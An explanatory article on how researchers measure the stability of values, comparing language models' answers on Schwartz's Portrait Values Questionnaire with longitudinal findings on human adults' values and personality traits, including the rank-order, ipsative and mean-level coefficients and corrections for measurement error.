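# How stable language models' values are compared with those of adult humans

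## What it means for values to be stable

In psychology, values are the broad goals that a person treats as important across many situations, such as security, independence or the welfare of other people. Psychologists call someone's values stable if the importance of those goals, or their order, stays much the same between measurements. They usually measure this by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. More recently, researchers have given these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and computed the same statistics from the answers. In this literature, a model's "values" are the pattern of its answers, and researchers can measure how much that pattern changes without settling whether anything lies behind it.

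Adults change throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters stay fixed after training for as long as that version is in use. But the model's answers also depend on the preceding text, so its apparent priorities may differ after a chat about chess and after one about poetry. Whether a model's values are more stable than a person's has no single answer, because psychologists measure stability in several ways that can give conflicting results.

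### Schwartz's ten values

Most of the relevant research on people and models rests on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. He derives them from three kinds of need that he considers universal: what the body needs, what people need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive. He argues, for example, that people value conformity because a group holds together only if its members curb impulses that would hurt one another. He arrives at ten basic values, which the table lists in their order around a circle.

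| Value | What a person who ranks it high wants | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success that others recognise as competence | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | pleasure and enjoyment | openness to change (partly self-enhancement) |
| Stimulation | novelty, excitement and challenge | openness to change |
| Self-direction | to think and act independently | openness to change |
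| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | the welfare of family, friends and others close by | self-transcendence |
| Tradition | to keep the customs of a culture or religion | conservation |
| Conformity | not to upset others or break social rules | conservation |
| Security | safety and order, for oneself and for society | conservation |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with power next to security. Neighbouring values are compatible. Someone who seeks personal success will often gain status along the way, so achievement is next to power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when the pursuit of novelty wears down respect for custom. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement in samples from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but their answers seem to show the same pattern of compatibility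 and conflict.

The importance of a value is therefore relative. Most people care about benevolence to some degree, and how they act depends on what they would give up for it. Schwartz describes a game in which 90 students in Israel divided money between themselves and an unseen partner. Among those who rated benevolence above the sample's median and power below it, 87 per cent made the cooperative choice. In each of the other three groups, 35 to 43 per cent did. Rating benevolence highly made little difference unless a student also rated power low, which is a reason to ask whether the whole order of a person's values is stable, as well as each value alone.

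### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values. Its 40-item version is called the PVQ-40. Each item describes a person in two sentences, without mentioning values as such. For example, one person is keen to be rich and to own expensive things (power), and another likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way (self-direction). Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz (2021) reasons in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people can recognise their own values in a description of somebody else even if they have never put those values into abstract words. Nine in ten respondents finish within eight minutes.

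Each value has three to six portraits, and a respondent's score on it is the average of their ratings of those portraits. The ten scores from one sitting make up a value profile. Because some people tick "like me" for almost everyone, researchers usually centre the scores, subtracting a respondent's average rating over all the portraits from each of their scores. If someone scores 3 on tradition and averages 3.5 overall, the centred score is −0.5, and tradition counts as slightly less important than that person's other values.

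Researchers disagree about whether to centre value scores. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a high average may carry real information, since a person who rates many values as very important may live more by values than one who rates them all as unimportant. Centring can also change results. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which the correlation between power and the personality trait agreeableness was −.57 with centred scores and −.25 with raw ones. Its effect on measured stability depends on the coefficient. Centring subtracts the same number from all of a person's scores, so it cannot change the order of that person's values, but it can change how the person compares with others. It also means that all ten values cannot gain importance at once.

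The PVQ-40 also does not specify a setting, such as work or home, because Schwartz conceives of basic values as holding across situations. He allows, though, that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can measure this by changing the instructions. So people's answers depend somewhat on context too, even if most studies of people do not look for it.

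The questionnaire measures values only moderately well. Schwartz checked in 97 samples whether the portraits for different values formed separate groups, as the theory predicts. All ten values were separate in 44 per cent of the samples. In 88 per cent, at least eight were separate and at most one pair of neighbouring values was mixed.

### How a language model fills in a questionnaire

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numerical parameters, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and do not change while people use the model. The context is all the text the model has received before it answers,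 including instructions, earlier conversation and the format of the question. Because the weights stay fixed, any difference between two answers by the same model to the same question comes from the context or from chance in the choice of tokens.

Later work has mostly built on the procedure in *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), which tested 21 models. In some tests, the researchers told the model to play a persona, either a fictional character such as Gandalf or a real person such as Marilyn Monroe. In others they gave no persona, so a chat model answered as its default assistant. A second copy of the same model then played a human user and opened a conversation on a fixed topic, for instance by asking for a joke or making the first move in a chess game. After a few messages, the researchers inserted one portrait from the PVQ-40, with the six answers lettered A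 to F in random order. The text ended where the model had to give a letter, and the researchers took the letter to which it gave the highest probability.

They did this separately for each of the 40 portraits, always after the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another. A human respondent, by contrast, works through the whole list and may well remember answering "very much like me" two items earlier. The scoring then followed the usual rules, including centring. Publications number the six answers differently. Borg and Bardi use 1 to 6, while Kovač and colleagues list codes from 1 to 5 for six options in their appendix, which looks like a slip. The numbering does not affect the coefficients below as long as the steps between answers are equal.

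Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by the group behind the 2024 study, includes a test of whether a model's answers have the structure that Schwartz found in people. The team places the 40 portraits on a plane so that portraits with similar answers lie close together, and computes an index of misfit, where 0 is a perfect fit and 0.2 a poor one. The fitting starts from the circle that the theory predicts, which probably makes a circular result more likely.

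### Rank-order stability and mean-level change

Suppose that researchers measure tradition in the same group of people twice. They can ask whether the people have kept their places relative to one another. Kovač and colleagues phrase it as "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" The answer is the rank-order stability of tradition, the correlation across individuals between the two sets of scores:

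*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s score on the first occasion, *y*ᵢ is their score on the second, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the group's averages. The coefficient runs from 1 (everyone keeps the same relative position) through 0 (the first score doesn't help predict the second) to −1 (the order is reversed). Applied to the raw scores, the formula gives Pearson's correlation. Many researchers, including Kovač and colleagues, first replace the scores with ranks, which gives Spearman's correlation. In studies of models the two occasions are two contexts, while in studies of people they are years apart. For example, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, had 270 young adults fill in the questionnaire three times at four-year intervals.

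They can also ask whether the group as a whole has come to care more about tradition. This is mean-level change, and researchers usually express it as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *SD*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the group's average scores on the two occasions, and *SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Dividing by *SD* expresses the shift relative to the ordinary differences between people. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as a small shift, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

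The two coefficients are independent of each other, as three people are enough to show.

| | First occasion | Later, case A | Later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank-order stability (*r*) | | 1 | −1 |
| Mean-level change (*d*) | | 1 | 0 |

On the first occasion the three scores for tradition are one point below, at and one point above the average, so their standard deviation (dividing by *n* − 1) is 1. In case A everyone's score rises by one point. The correlation between the two occasions is therefore perfect (*r* = 1), but the average has risen by one standard deviation, which is a large change. In case B the average stays the same, but the person who cared most about tradition now cares least. A researcher who looked only at averages would report perfect stability in case B, and one who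 looked only at correlations would report it in case A.

Researchers may calculate *d* using the standard deviation from the first occasion, a pooled figure from both occasions, or the standard deviation of the individual changes, and these can give very different results. In case A everyone changed by the same amount, so the individual changes have no spread, and using their standard deviation would make *d* infinite.

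With language models the difficulty is more serious, because a default assistant is a single respondent. It has no rank within a group, and there is no standard deviation between people to divide by. Some researchers get around this by repeating the questionnaire with the answer options shuffled and treating each repeat as a separate respondent. The standard deviation then describes the scatter of one model's answers. If a score shifts by half a point and people typically differ by one point, *d* is 0.5. If the model's repeats differ by only a tenth of a point, the same shift gives a *d* of 5, even though the score moved equally far in both cases.

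### Ipsative stability

The third coefficient leaves other people out. Ipsative stability is the correlation, within one individual, between the order of that individual's values on two occasions or in two contexts. Jane drops out of the question, which becomes, in the wording of Kovač and colleagues, "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Benevolence?" Researchers rank the ten values by importance on each occasion and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Without ties it reduces to

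*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*g*ⱼ² / [*k*(*k*² − 1)]

where *k* is the number of values and *g*ⱼ is the number of places by which value *j* has moved. With ten values the denominator is 990. If two neighbours in someone's order change places and the rest stay put, *ρ* is still .99. If the most important value falls to the bottom and the least important rises to the top, with the other eight untouched, *ρ* drops to about .02.

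An example with two people and three values shows how ipsative stability differs from rank-order stability. Ana first scores 6 on benevolence, 4 on tradition and 1 on power, and later scores 5, 2 and 1. Ben first scores 5, 3 and 2, and later scores 6, 4 and 2. Both rank benevolence first, tradition second and power third both times, so each has an ipsative stability of 1. But Ana scored higher than Ben on tradition at first and lower later, so the rank-order stability of tradition for this pair is −1. If Ben had instead scored 4, 6 and 2 the second time, his top two values would have swapped places and his ipsative stability would have been .5.

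Ipsative stability is the only one of the three coefficients that makes immediate sense for a default assistant, since it needs only one respondent. In most societies, however, people tend to rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even strangers have similar profiles, and part of any person's ipsative stability comes from their resemblance to the average. Some psychologists therefore subtract the group's average profile and measure the stability of the remainder, which they call distinctive profile stability. Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, found an average stability over three years of .66 for the overall profiles and .45 for the distinctive ones. A model can likewise score high on ipsative stability by giving the conventional order of priorities in every conversation, whatever persona it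 is supposed to play.

Studies of language models often report a single coefficient that is an average of many. Kovač and colleagues used five conversation topics and averaged the correlation over the ten pairs of topics. For rank-order stability, they also averaged over the ten values.

### Measurement error

Even if nobody's values changed over a week, people's answers to the PVQ-40 would still differ a little between the start and the end of it, because people misread a portrait, hesitate between "like me" and "somewhat like me", or answer in a bad mood. Each observed score combines a true score and a random error. The errors widen the spread of the scores, which increases the denominator of *r*, but because the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, they add nothing to the numerator on average. The correlation is therefore too low, which makes values look less stable than they are.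 Cohen's *d* also shrinks, because it is divided by the wider spread.

The remedy is to find out how noisy the instrument is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. The direct way to estimate it is test-retest reliability, the agreement between two measurements so close together that no real change is likely. With a reliability for each occasion, the standard correction is

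*r* (true) = *r* (observed) / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose that people's scores for tradition correlate .50 across ten years and that the reliability is .64 both times. Even with no true change, measurement error would limit the observed correlation to .64, the square root of .64 × .64. Dividing .50 by .64 corrects for this error and gives about .78, which indicates fairly high stability rather than the moderate stability suggested by the observed correlation.

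Schwartz gives an average reliability of .64 for the ten scores of the PVQ-40, with a range from .47 to .75. These are alpha coefficients, which measure how closely the answers to the different portraits for one value go together within a single sitting, and they can understate reliability over time. Universalism, for example, covers both fairness to strangers and care for nature. A person may feel strongly about only one of these, which lowers alpha, and still give the same answers a week later. Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of .50 to .67 if the reliability is .75, but to 1.06, which is impossible for a correlation, if the reliability is .47. For an ipsative coefficient, the alpha of a single value is no use, and the researcher needs a short-interval retest of the whole profile.

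The idea of a retest does not fit language models well. If researchers feed a model exactly the same text and take the most probable letter, it gives the same answer every time, so the retest reliability is 1 and they learn nothing about error. They have to vary something, such as the order of the answers. Even then, the noise may not be random. A model that favours the letter A in one context will also favour it in the next, and if the answers stay in the same order, this shared error will raise the correlation between contexts, whereas independent errors would lower it. Researchers also have to decide which changes in the text count as noise and which count as a new occasion. Kovač and colleagues treated the order of the answers as noise to average away and studied the effect of the conversation topic, although neither should affect how much somebody values tradition.

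## How stable adults' values are over years

Researchers who compare the stability of language models' values with that of humans most often take their human standard from Vecchione and colleagues' eight-year study of young adults. Psychologists have also followed older people and national samples, in one case for 26 years, and some of those studies give much lower stability coefficients.

### Young adults, children and soldiers

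The 270 participants were all in their twenties. Averaged over the ten values, rank-order stability was .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four, so participants' positions relative to one another became more stable as they got older. Their own priorities among the values also became more stable. The ipsative correlation was above .45 for three quarters of participants over the first four years, and above .61 for three quarters over the next four.

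Over the same period, conservation, self-transcendence and power values became more important to the group on average, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level. Vecchione and colleagues also correlated individuals' changes across values and found that they followed Schwartz's circle. When people came to care more about one value, its neighbours on the circle tended to become more important to them too, and its opposites less important. Random errors in answering the questionnaire would not produce that pattern, so at least part of the change was probably real.

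*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023), by the group behind *Stick to your role!*, gives the eight-year human coefficients that serve as the yardstick, value by value, for comparison with ChatGPT. It also includes two other samples. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, followed 382 pupils, aged ten at the start, through six rounds of the questionnaire in two years. Sundberg (2016) tested Swedish soldiers before and after a six-month tour in Afghanistan.

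| Value | Young adults, 8 years: mean change (*d*) | Young adults, 8 years: rank-order *r* | Children aged 10–12, 2 years: rank-order *r* | Soldiers, 6 months: rank-order *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.20 | .57 | .48 | .84 |
| Achievement | −0.23 | .59 | .39 | .79 |
| Hedonism | −0.06 | .57 | .70 | .91 |
| Stimulation | −0.20 | .82 | .73 | .74 |
| Self-direction | 0.17 | .77 | .63 | .88 |
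| Universalism | 0.40 | .65 | .49 | .82 |
| Benevolence | 0.23 | .75 | .51 | .92 |
| Tradition | 0.04 | .68 | .59 | .57 |
| Conformity | 0.53 | .66 | .40 | .92 |
| Security | 0.22 | .51 | .77 | .83 |
| Average | | .66 | .57 | .82 |

Among the young adults, conformity rose by half a standard deviation, the largest shift of the ten values, but its rank-order stability was exactly average. Most of them came to care more about not upsetting others, but their ranking relative to one another changed little. Security rose by less than half as much, but people's ranking on it changed the most.

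The eight-year figures fit what Vecchione and colleagues report for shorter intervals. The averages move in the same directions, and the eight-year correlation of .66 is a little below the two four-year correlations, as expected over a longer period. Kovač and colleagues also give an average ipsative correlation of .59 for the eight years. This is plausible given the quartiles of .45 and .61, though an average can only be compared roughly with quartiles.

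Measuring values on three occasions makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap between .66 and 1 is measurement error. If the questionnaire had no error, and people's changes in the second four years were unrelated to their changes in the first four, the eight-year correlation would be the product of the two four-year correlations, .69 × .77 = .53. Error would explain why the actual figure is higher, at .66, because it lowers each correlation once and so lowers the product twice. Dividing .53 by .66 gives a reliability of about .80, and correcting .66 for that reliability gives about .82. This is a rough calculation from averages. It assumes that the published coefficients are uncorrected, and it would mislead if people who drifted away from their earlier values tended to drift back. But a reliability of .80 would explain how the correlations could reach .77, when Schwartz's average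 alpha of .64 for the PVQ-40 would cap them at about .64. These participants seem to have answered more consistently over time than alpha suggests.

The soldiers kept their rank order strikingly well (.82) through a tour that Kovač and colleagues describe as an extreme influence, but the interval was only half a year. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite retests after just six weeks with an average correlation of .75, lower than the soldiers' correlation over six months. Differences between samples and questionnaires probably explain this, so the soldiers' figure is hard to interpret on its own. A high rank-order correlation would also miss any change that the tour produced in all the soldiers alike.

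### Older and broader samples

Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, searched for all studies that had measured Schwartz's values at least twice in the same adults, and found 19 publications with 25 samples. Rank-order stability was moderate to high, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. Averages changed little, and the changes rarely matched the predictions of the theory or of comparisons between people of different ages. Values outside Schwartz's scheme seem similarly stable. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a study with scales such as materialism and collectivism, found rank-order stability over three years nearly as high as that of personality traits.

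*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed a national sample of 3,962 people in New Zealand, aged 25 to 75, over three years. It calls value priorities "highly stable", except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, summarising the same study, call the stability moderate.

The New Zealand study also shows why researchers usually centre value scores. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that participants' uncentred ratings fell over the three years on all four wider groups of values. It seems unlikely that participants came to care less about everything, and they may instead have ticked lower answers the second time, as people sometimes do when they repeat a survey. Centring the scores would have removed this general drop.

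The Dutch evidence covers a much longer period, from 2008 to 2020. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers 1,599 people from a panel of households drawn at random from the population register. They were aged 16 to 84 at the start and answered the values questions in all seven rounds. Instead of completing a Schwartz questionnaire, they rated items from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, such as "a world at peace" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their lives. The researchers sorted these items into nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition. Stimulation and power were each measured by a single item.

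Over the twelve years, rank-order stability averaged .44, ranging from .38 for power to .48 for self-direction. That is well below .66, although the interval is only 50% longer. The order in which each person ranked their own values was more stable, with an average ipsative correlation of .61. Participants varied widely, with a median of .70, a quarter scoring below .47, and a few almost completely reversing their order.

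Leijen and colleagues kept only the quarter of the original panel with complete records, and these people were older and slightly better educated than those who left. People who stay in a survey for twelve years may also be unusually steady in other ways. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered all the values questions at least once up to 2019, which gave them 10,860 people with an average of three observations each. They allowed for the 2008 economic crisis by including unemployment and economic growth in the model. On average, universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, and stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015. Over eleven years, these shifts total roughly 0.23 and 0.17, which are small by the usual rule of thumb.

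Germany has the longest records. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two panels. The first consists of highly educated people with ties to the peace movement, recruited as children and teenagers in 1985. The analysis covers 242 of them from 1999, when they were about 28, to 2017. They rated ten items, one for each of Schwartz's values. The second panel is representative of the general population, and the analysis covers 7,833 of its members, born between 1966 and 1978 and surveyed between 1990 and 2016. They rated life goals, such as having children or career success, on a scale with only four points. Before using these data, the researchers gave both sets of questions and a 21-item version of the PVQ to about a thousand other Germans, and the answers fell into roughly the same four wider groups of values.

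Among the peace activists, the rank-order correlations between consecutive rounds, three and a half years apart, ranged from .48 to .69. In the general population they ranged from .32 to .72, over intervals of two to nine years. These correlations are for the four wider groups of values, so they are not strictly comparable with those for single values.

### Whether values settle in early adulthood

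Many researchers have assumed that people form their values while growing up and keep them from early adulthood on. If so, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, call this assumption the "age stability" hypothesis and contrast it with "situational influence", the idea that adults' values keep changing in response to new events. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, noted that psychologists assumed adult values to be relatively stable but had done little to test this.

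Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values do not remain stable in adulthood. One of their two main arguments is that average ratings kept changing. Between their late twenties and their mid-forties, the peace activists raised their average rating of conservation from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, a rise of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Self-transcendence rose by less than half as much, and self-enhancement fell slightly. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its old level. In the general population, the averages changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties and then levelled off. Conservation and self-transcendence rose there too, while self-enhancement and openness to change fell.

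The size of the changes in the general population is uncertain. For 1990, self-transcendence scores highest of the four groups of values in the raw averages, but lowest in the curves that the researchers fitted to the same data. The directions of the changes are easier to trust, since most of them match those among the activists.

The other argument rests on the intraclass correlation. To compute it, researchers split the variation in all the scores into the part that lies between people and the part that lies between one person's own answers on different occasions:

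ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The coefficient was .55 to .58 for the activists and .45 to .50 for the general population. Smallenbroek and colleagues therefore attribute around 45 per cent of the variation among the activists, and about half or slightly more of that in the general population, to change within individuals. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found coefficients of .45 to .59 in the Dutch panel and interpreted them the same way.

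That reading is too strong, because the variance within people includes measurement error. In this kind of model, the intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between people's scores on any two occasions. A value of .55 is therefore roughly equivalent to a rank-order correlation of .55, which other researchers would call moderate stability. The evidence for lasting change comes from the individual trends, meaning how far each person's scores rose or fell steadily over the years. These trends accounted for only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation among the activists. In the general population, they accounted for about 5 per cent for three of the four groups of values and 10 per cent for conservation. Most of the remaining variation within people must be error or temporary fluctuation.

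The Dutch researchers also disagree about whether older and younger people differ in their values because individuals change as they age or because they grew up in different times. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no statistical model can fully separate the effects of age, generation and period without further assumptions. Leijen and colleagues divided their sample into four generations and attributed most of the differences to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth cohorts, let the rate of change vary with age, and attributed most of the differences to age. Both teams agree that people born later value hedonism more.

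The studies also agree that most adults' values change slowly and that younger adults' values change fastest. Leijen and colleagues estimate that Millennials, who were about 21 on average at the start, lowered their rating of stimulation by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over twelve years, while Baby-boomers, who were about 54, lowered theirs by about a fifth of a point. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, which contradicts the common belief that people become steadily more conformist with age. Values therefore don't seem to settle completely in early adulthood, but the changes after about 40 are small.

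### Age, interval and the choice of yardstick

Rank-order stability generally rises from adolescence into middle age. Vecchione and colleagues followed pupils aged 15 to 18 and found stability of .30 to .56 over three years, but they split the ten values into 19 narrower ones, which tends to make each score less reliable. Data from the German general population allow a cleaner comparison, because the questions stayed the same as people grew older. The table gives the average correlation over the four wider groups, calculated from the published figures.

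| Average age at the two measurements | Interval | Average rank-order *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 23 | 2 years | .45 |
| 23 and 26 | 3 years | .54 |
| 26 and 35 | 9 years | .45 |
| 35 and 39 | 4 years | .58 |
| 42 and 46 | 4 years | .64 |

People in their forties kept their places relative to one another better over four years than people in their early twenties did over two. Among the Dutch generations, average stability over twelve years was likewise higher for baby-boomers (.47) than for Millennials (.34), though the generation born before 1946 was slightly less stable (.40) than the baby-boomers. Leijen and colleagues suggest that thoughts of mortality may unsettle the values of the very old, or that some of them find the questions harder to understand. Among the peace activists, however, openness to change became more stable with age while conservation became less so, and average stability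 did not rise.

Measured stability depends only weakly on the interval between rounds. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was .53 both for the first pair of rounds, one year apart, and for the last pair, three years apart. Over twelve years it fell only to .44. If values drifted at a steady rate and the questions measured them perfectly, a correlation that had dropped to .53 after one year would be close to zero after twelve. Most of the drop must therefore happen almost at once, so it reflects measurement error and passing moods more than changes in values. If we take the one-year figure as the reliability of the questions, the corrected stability over twelve years is .44 / .53, or about .83, close to the rough estimate of .82 for the young adults over eight years. The two estimates rest on different assumptions and the match may be partly luck, but much of the gap between .66 and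 .44 probably comes from the questionnaires, since the PVQ-40 has at least three portraits for every value and the Dutch panel has as few as one item.

The coefficient of .66 is higher than the Dutch figures, most of the German ones, and the average of .56 that Smallenbroek and Stanciu report from earlier studies over one to two years. It comes from people at an age when values are still settling, and from a fairly long interval. Middle-aged people who filled in the PVQ-40 twice, eight years apart, would probably have a coefficient above .66, but none of these studies covers that case.

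A mean change of 0.53 is large for adults. In the Dutch analysis of people aged 25 to 70, none of the average yearly shifts adds up to half of that over eleven years. The ipsative figure of .59, however, is close to the Dutch average of .61 and well above the .48 for Dutch Millennials, the group nearest in age.

The size of the young adults' sample is also uncertain. Leijen and colleagues report 107 people, aged 21 to 22 at the start, whereas Vecchione and colleagues report 270. The smaller number may be those who stayed for all eight years. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of .66 for a single value runs from .59 to .72 with 270 people and from .54 to .76 with 107. Both intervals exclude the Dutch average of .44. A model with a rank-order stability of .50 would therefore look less stable than the young adults but more stable than the Dutch panel.

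## How stable personality traits are over a lifetime

The longest record of people's values covers 26 years, and none of the value correlations above spans more than 12. Psychologists have followed personality traits for much longer, in one case for 63 years, so trait studies come closest to showing how much of a person's standing relative to others lasts a lifetime. A trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, whereas a value is a goal a person considers important. Someone can value kindness, for example, without usually acting kindly. Most researchers describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is called emotional stability.

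### Rank order at different ages

In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) compare their results on rank-order stability with those of an older meta-analysis of 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. In that meta-analysis, the average correlation over 6.7 years was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, and it levelled off at about .74 between the ages of 50 and 70.

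*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer meta-analysis, covers studies published since 2005, with 178,503 people in the rank-order analysis. Like the older analysis, it found that stability rises steeply in early life, but it found little sign of a further rise after 25. This affects how far a benchmark based on people in their twenties can be trusted. According to the older figures, their rank order will be much more stable at 50 than it is now, while according to the newer ones it is already about as stable as it will get. The newer analysis also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones, which is a reason to expect lower coefficients for ten separate values than for a few broad groups of values.

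Researchers still disagree about how stable personality traits are in the second half of life. *Personality Plasticity After Age 30* (Terracciano, Costa and McCrae, 2006) lists three predictions from earlier summaries: stability levels off at 30, levels off at 50, or peaks at 50 and then declines. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the decline has not appeared consistently.

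### Average levels

People's average scores also change, mostly toward what psychologists call maturity. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that people become more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially dominant, especially between 20 and 40. Openness and sociability rise in adolescence and fall in old age. The changes within a single decade were a quarter or a third of a standard deviation. If they accumulated, conscientiousness and emotional stability would rise by a full standard deviation between 20 and 70. But the studies followed people for only about seven years on average, so this total combines changes measured in different people at different ages. The 2022 meta-analysis found slightly smaller lifetime changes overall, but a larger gain in emotional stability.

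The newest estimates come from Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, who combined eight panel studies from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands with 166,971 participants. They estimated the average level of each trait at every age from 15 to 90, then calculated its net and cumulative change. Net change is the difference between the average levels at 15 and 90. Cumulative change adds up the size of every yearly change, whether up or down.

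| Trait | Net change, age 15 to 90 (*d*) | Cumulative change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 1.48 |

Extraversion has the largest net change and the smallest cumulative one, because it falls fairly steadily. The cumulative figures are probably too high, because every yearly average contains some sampling error and errors cannot cancel out in a sum of absolute differences. The total would be above zero even if nobody changed. The net changes are more reliable and average about half a standard deviation. Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over life. They rated the Big Five as more fixed than almost everything else on the list, including self-esteem and life satisfaction, but in the panels the traits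 changed about as much as these did, and often more.

### Fifty years and sixty-three years

Damian and colleagues used an American survey of high-school students from 1960. Fifty years later, 1,795 of the students described themselves again on the same ten traits, including calmness, tidiness and leadership. They were about 16 the first time and 67 the second. Rank-order stability averaged .23, ranging from .09 for impulsiveness to .34 for culture (a taste for art and refinement). To estimate measurement error, the researchers used data from 38 other people who had taken the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Retest reliability averaged about .78, and correcting for it raised the average stability to .31. A person's rank on a trait at 16 therefore only weakly predicts their rank at 67, accounting for about a tenth of the differences between people (.31 squared).

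The average trait shifted by 0.63 standard deviations. The largest rise, 1.64, was in "mature personality", which covers working efficiently and accepting responsibility. Some of the measured change may come from the 1960 data, which contain only total scores. A skipped question looks the same as a zero in those totals, so skipped questions would make the teenagers' averages too low. In a separate sample, people in their sixties differed from people in their twenties by only about 0.25 standard deviations, but that comparison misses any change between 16 and the twenties.

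Damian and colleagues also counted how many individuals had changed by more than measurement error would explain. They divided each person's change by the standard error of the difference between two scores, and called the change reliable if the result was beyond ±1.96. On any one trait, about 40 per cent of people had changed reliably, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Across the ten traits, 97.9 per cent had changed reliably on at least one, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance if the traits were independent.

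The ipsative stability of the ten-trait profiles averaged .37. It still averaged .25 when the researchers paired each teenager's profile with the later profile of a randomly chosen participant, because most people's profiles resemble the common one. After they removed the common profile, the distinctive stability was .17, against .01 for random pairs. Damian and colleagues cite average profile stabilities of .74 for students over one year and .86 for twins in mid-adulthood over five years. Profile stability was also .37 in an earlier study of 74 people between the ages of 20 and 35, so the coefficient may fall little after the first fifteen years, though the two samples are hard to compare.

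The longest follow-up found almost no stability. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) traced members of a representative sample of Scots born in 1936. Teachers had rated them at about 14 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and conscientiousness, with one question for each. The 174 who took part at 77, out of the original 1,208, rated themselves on the same questions and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. No positive correlation between the two ages was statistically significant, and the highest was .12.

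The raters had changed, so the result doesn't show that thirteen more years erased what was left of the teenage rank order. At 77, the participants' own ratings correlated only .26 to .48 with those of their friends and relatives. If teachers and pupils agree about as well as that, a true stability of .31 would appear as a correlation of only .08 to .15, and in a sample of 174 a correlation has to reach about .15 to be significant. Harris and colleagues could therefore have studied people as stable as the Americans and still found no significant correlation. When they combined the later ratings in a model that allowed for differences between raters, the stability estimates were .26 for steadiness of mood, with a confidence interval from .02 to .50, and .22 for conscientiousness. The model makes strong assumptions, which Harris and colleagues admit would favour finding stability.

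Other studies support the explanation about raters. In Hawaii, correlations between teachers' ratings of primary-school children and the children's own self-ratings about 40 years later ranged from .00 to .29. When interviewers rated the adults instead, the correlation for agreeableness rose from .08 to .19. Starting age also matters. Harris and colleagues cite a study of men who took the same personality test at about 47 and 77, with correlations from .28 to .74.

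### How the correlation falls with time

The simplest model assumes that people lose the same fraction of their earlier standing every year. If *s* is the correlation after one year, the correlation after *t* years is

*r*(*t*) = *s*ᵗ

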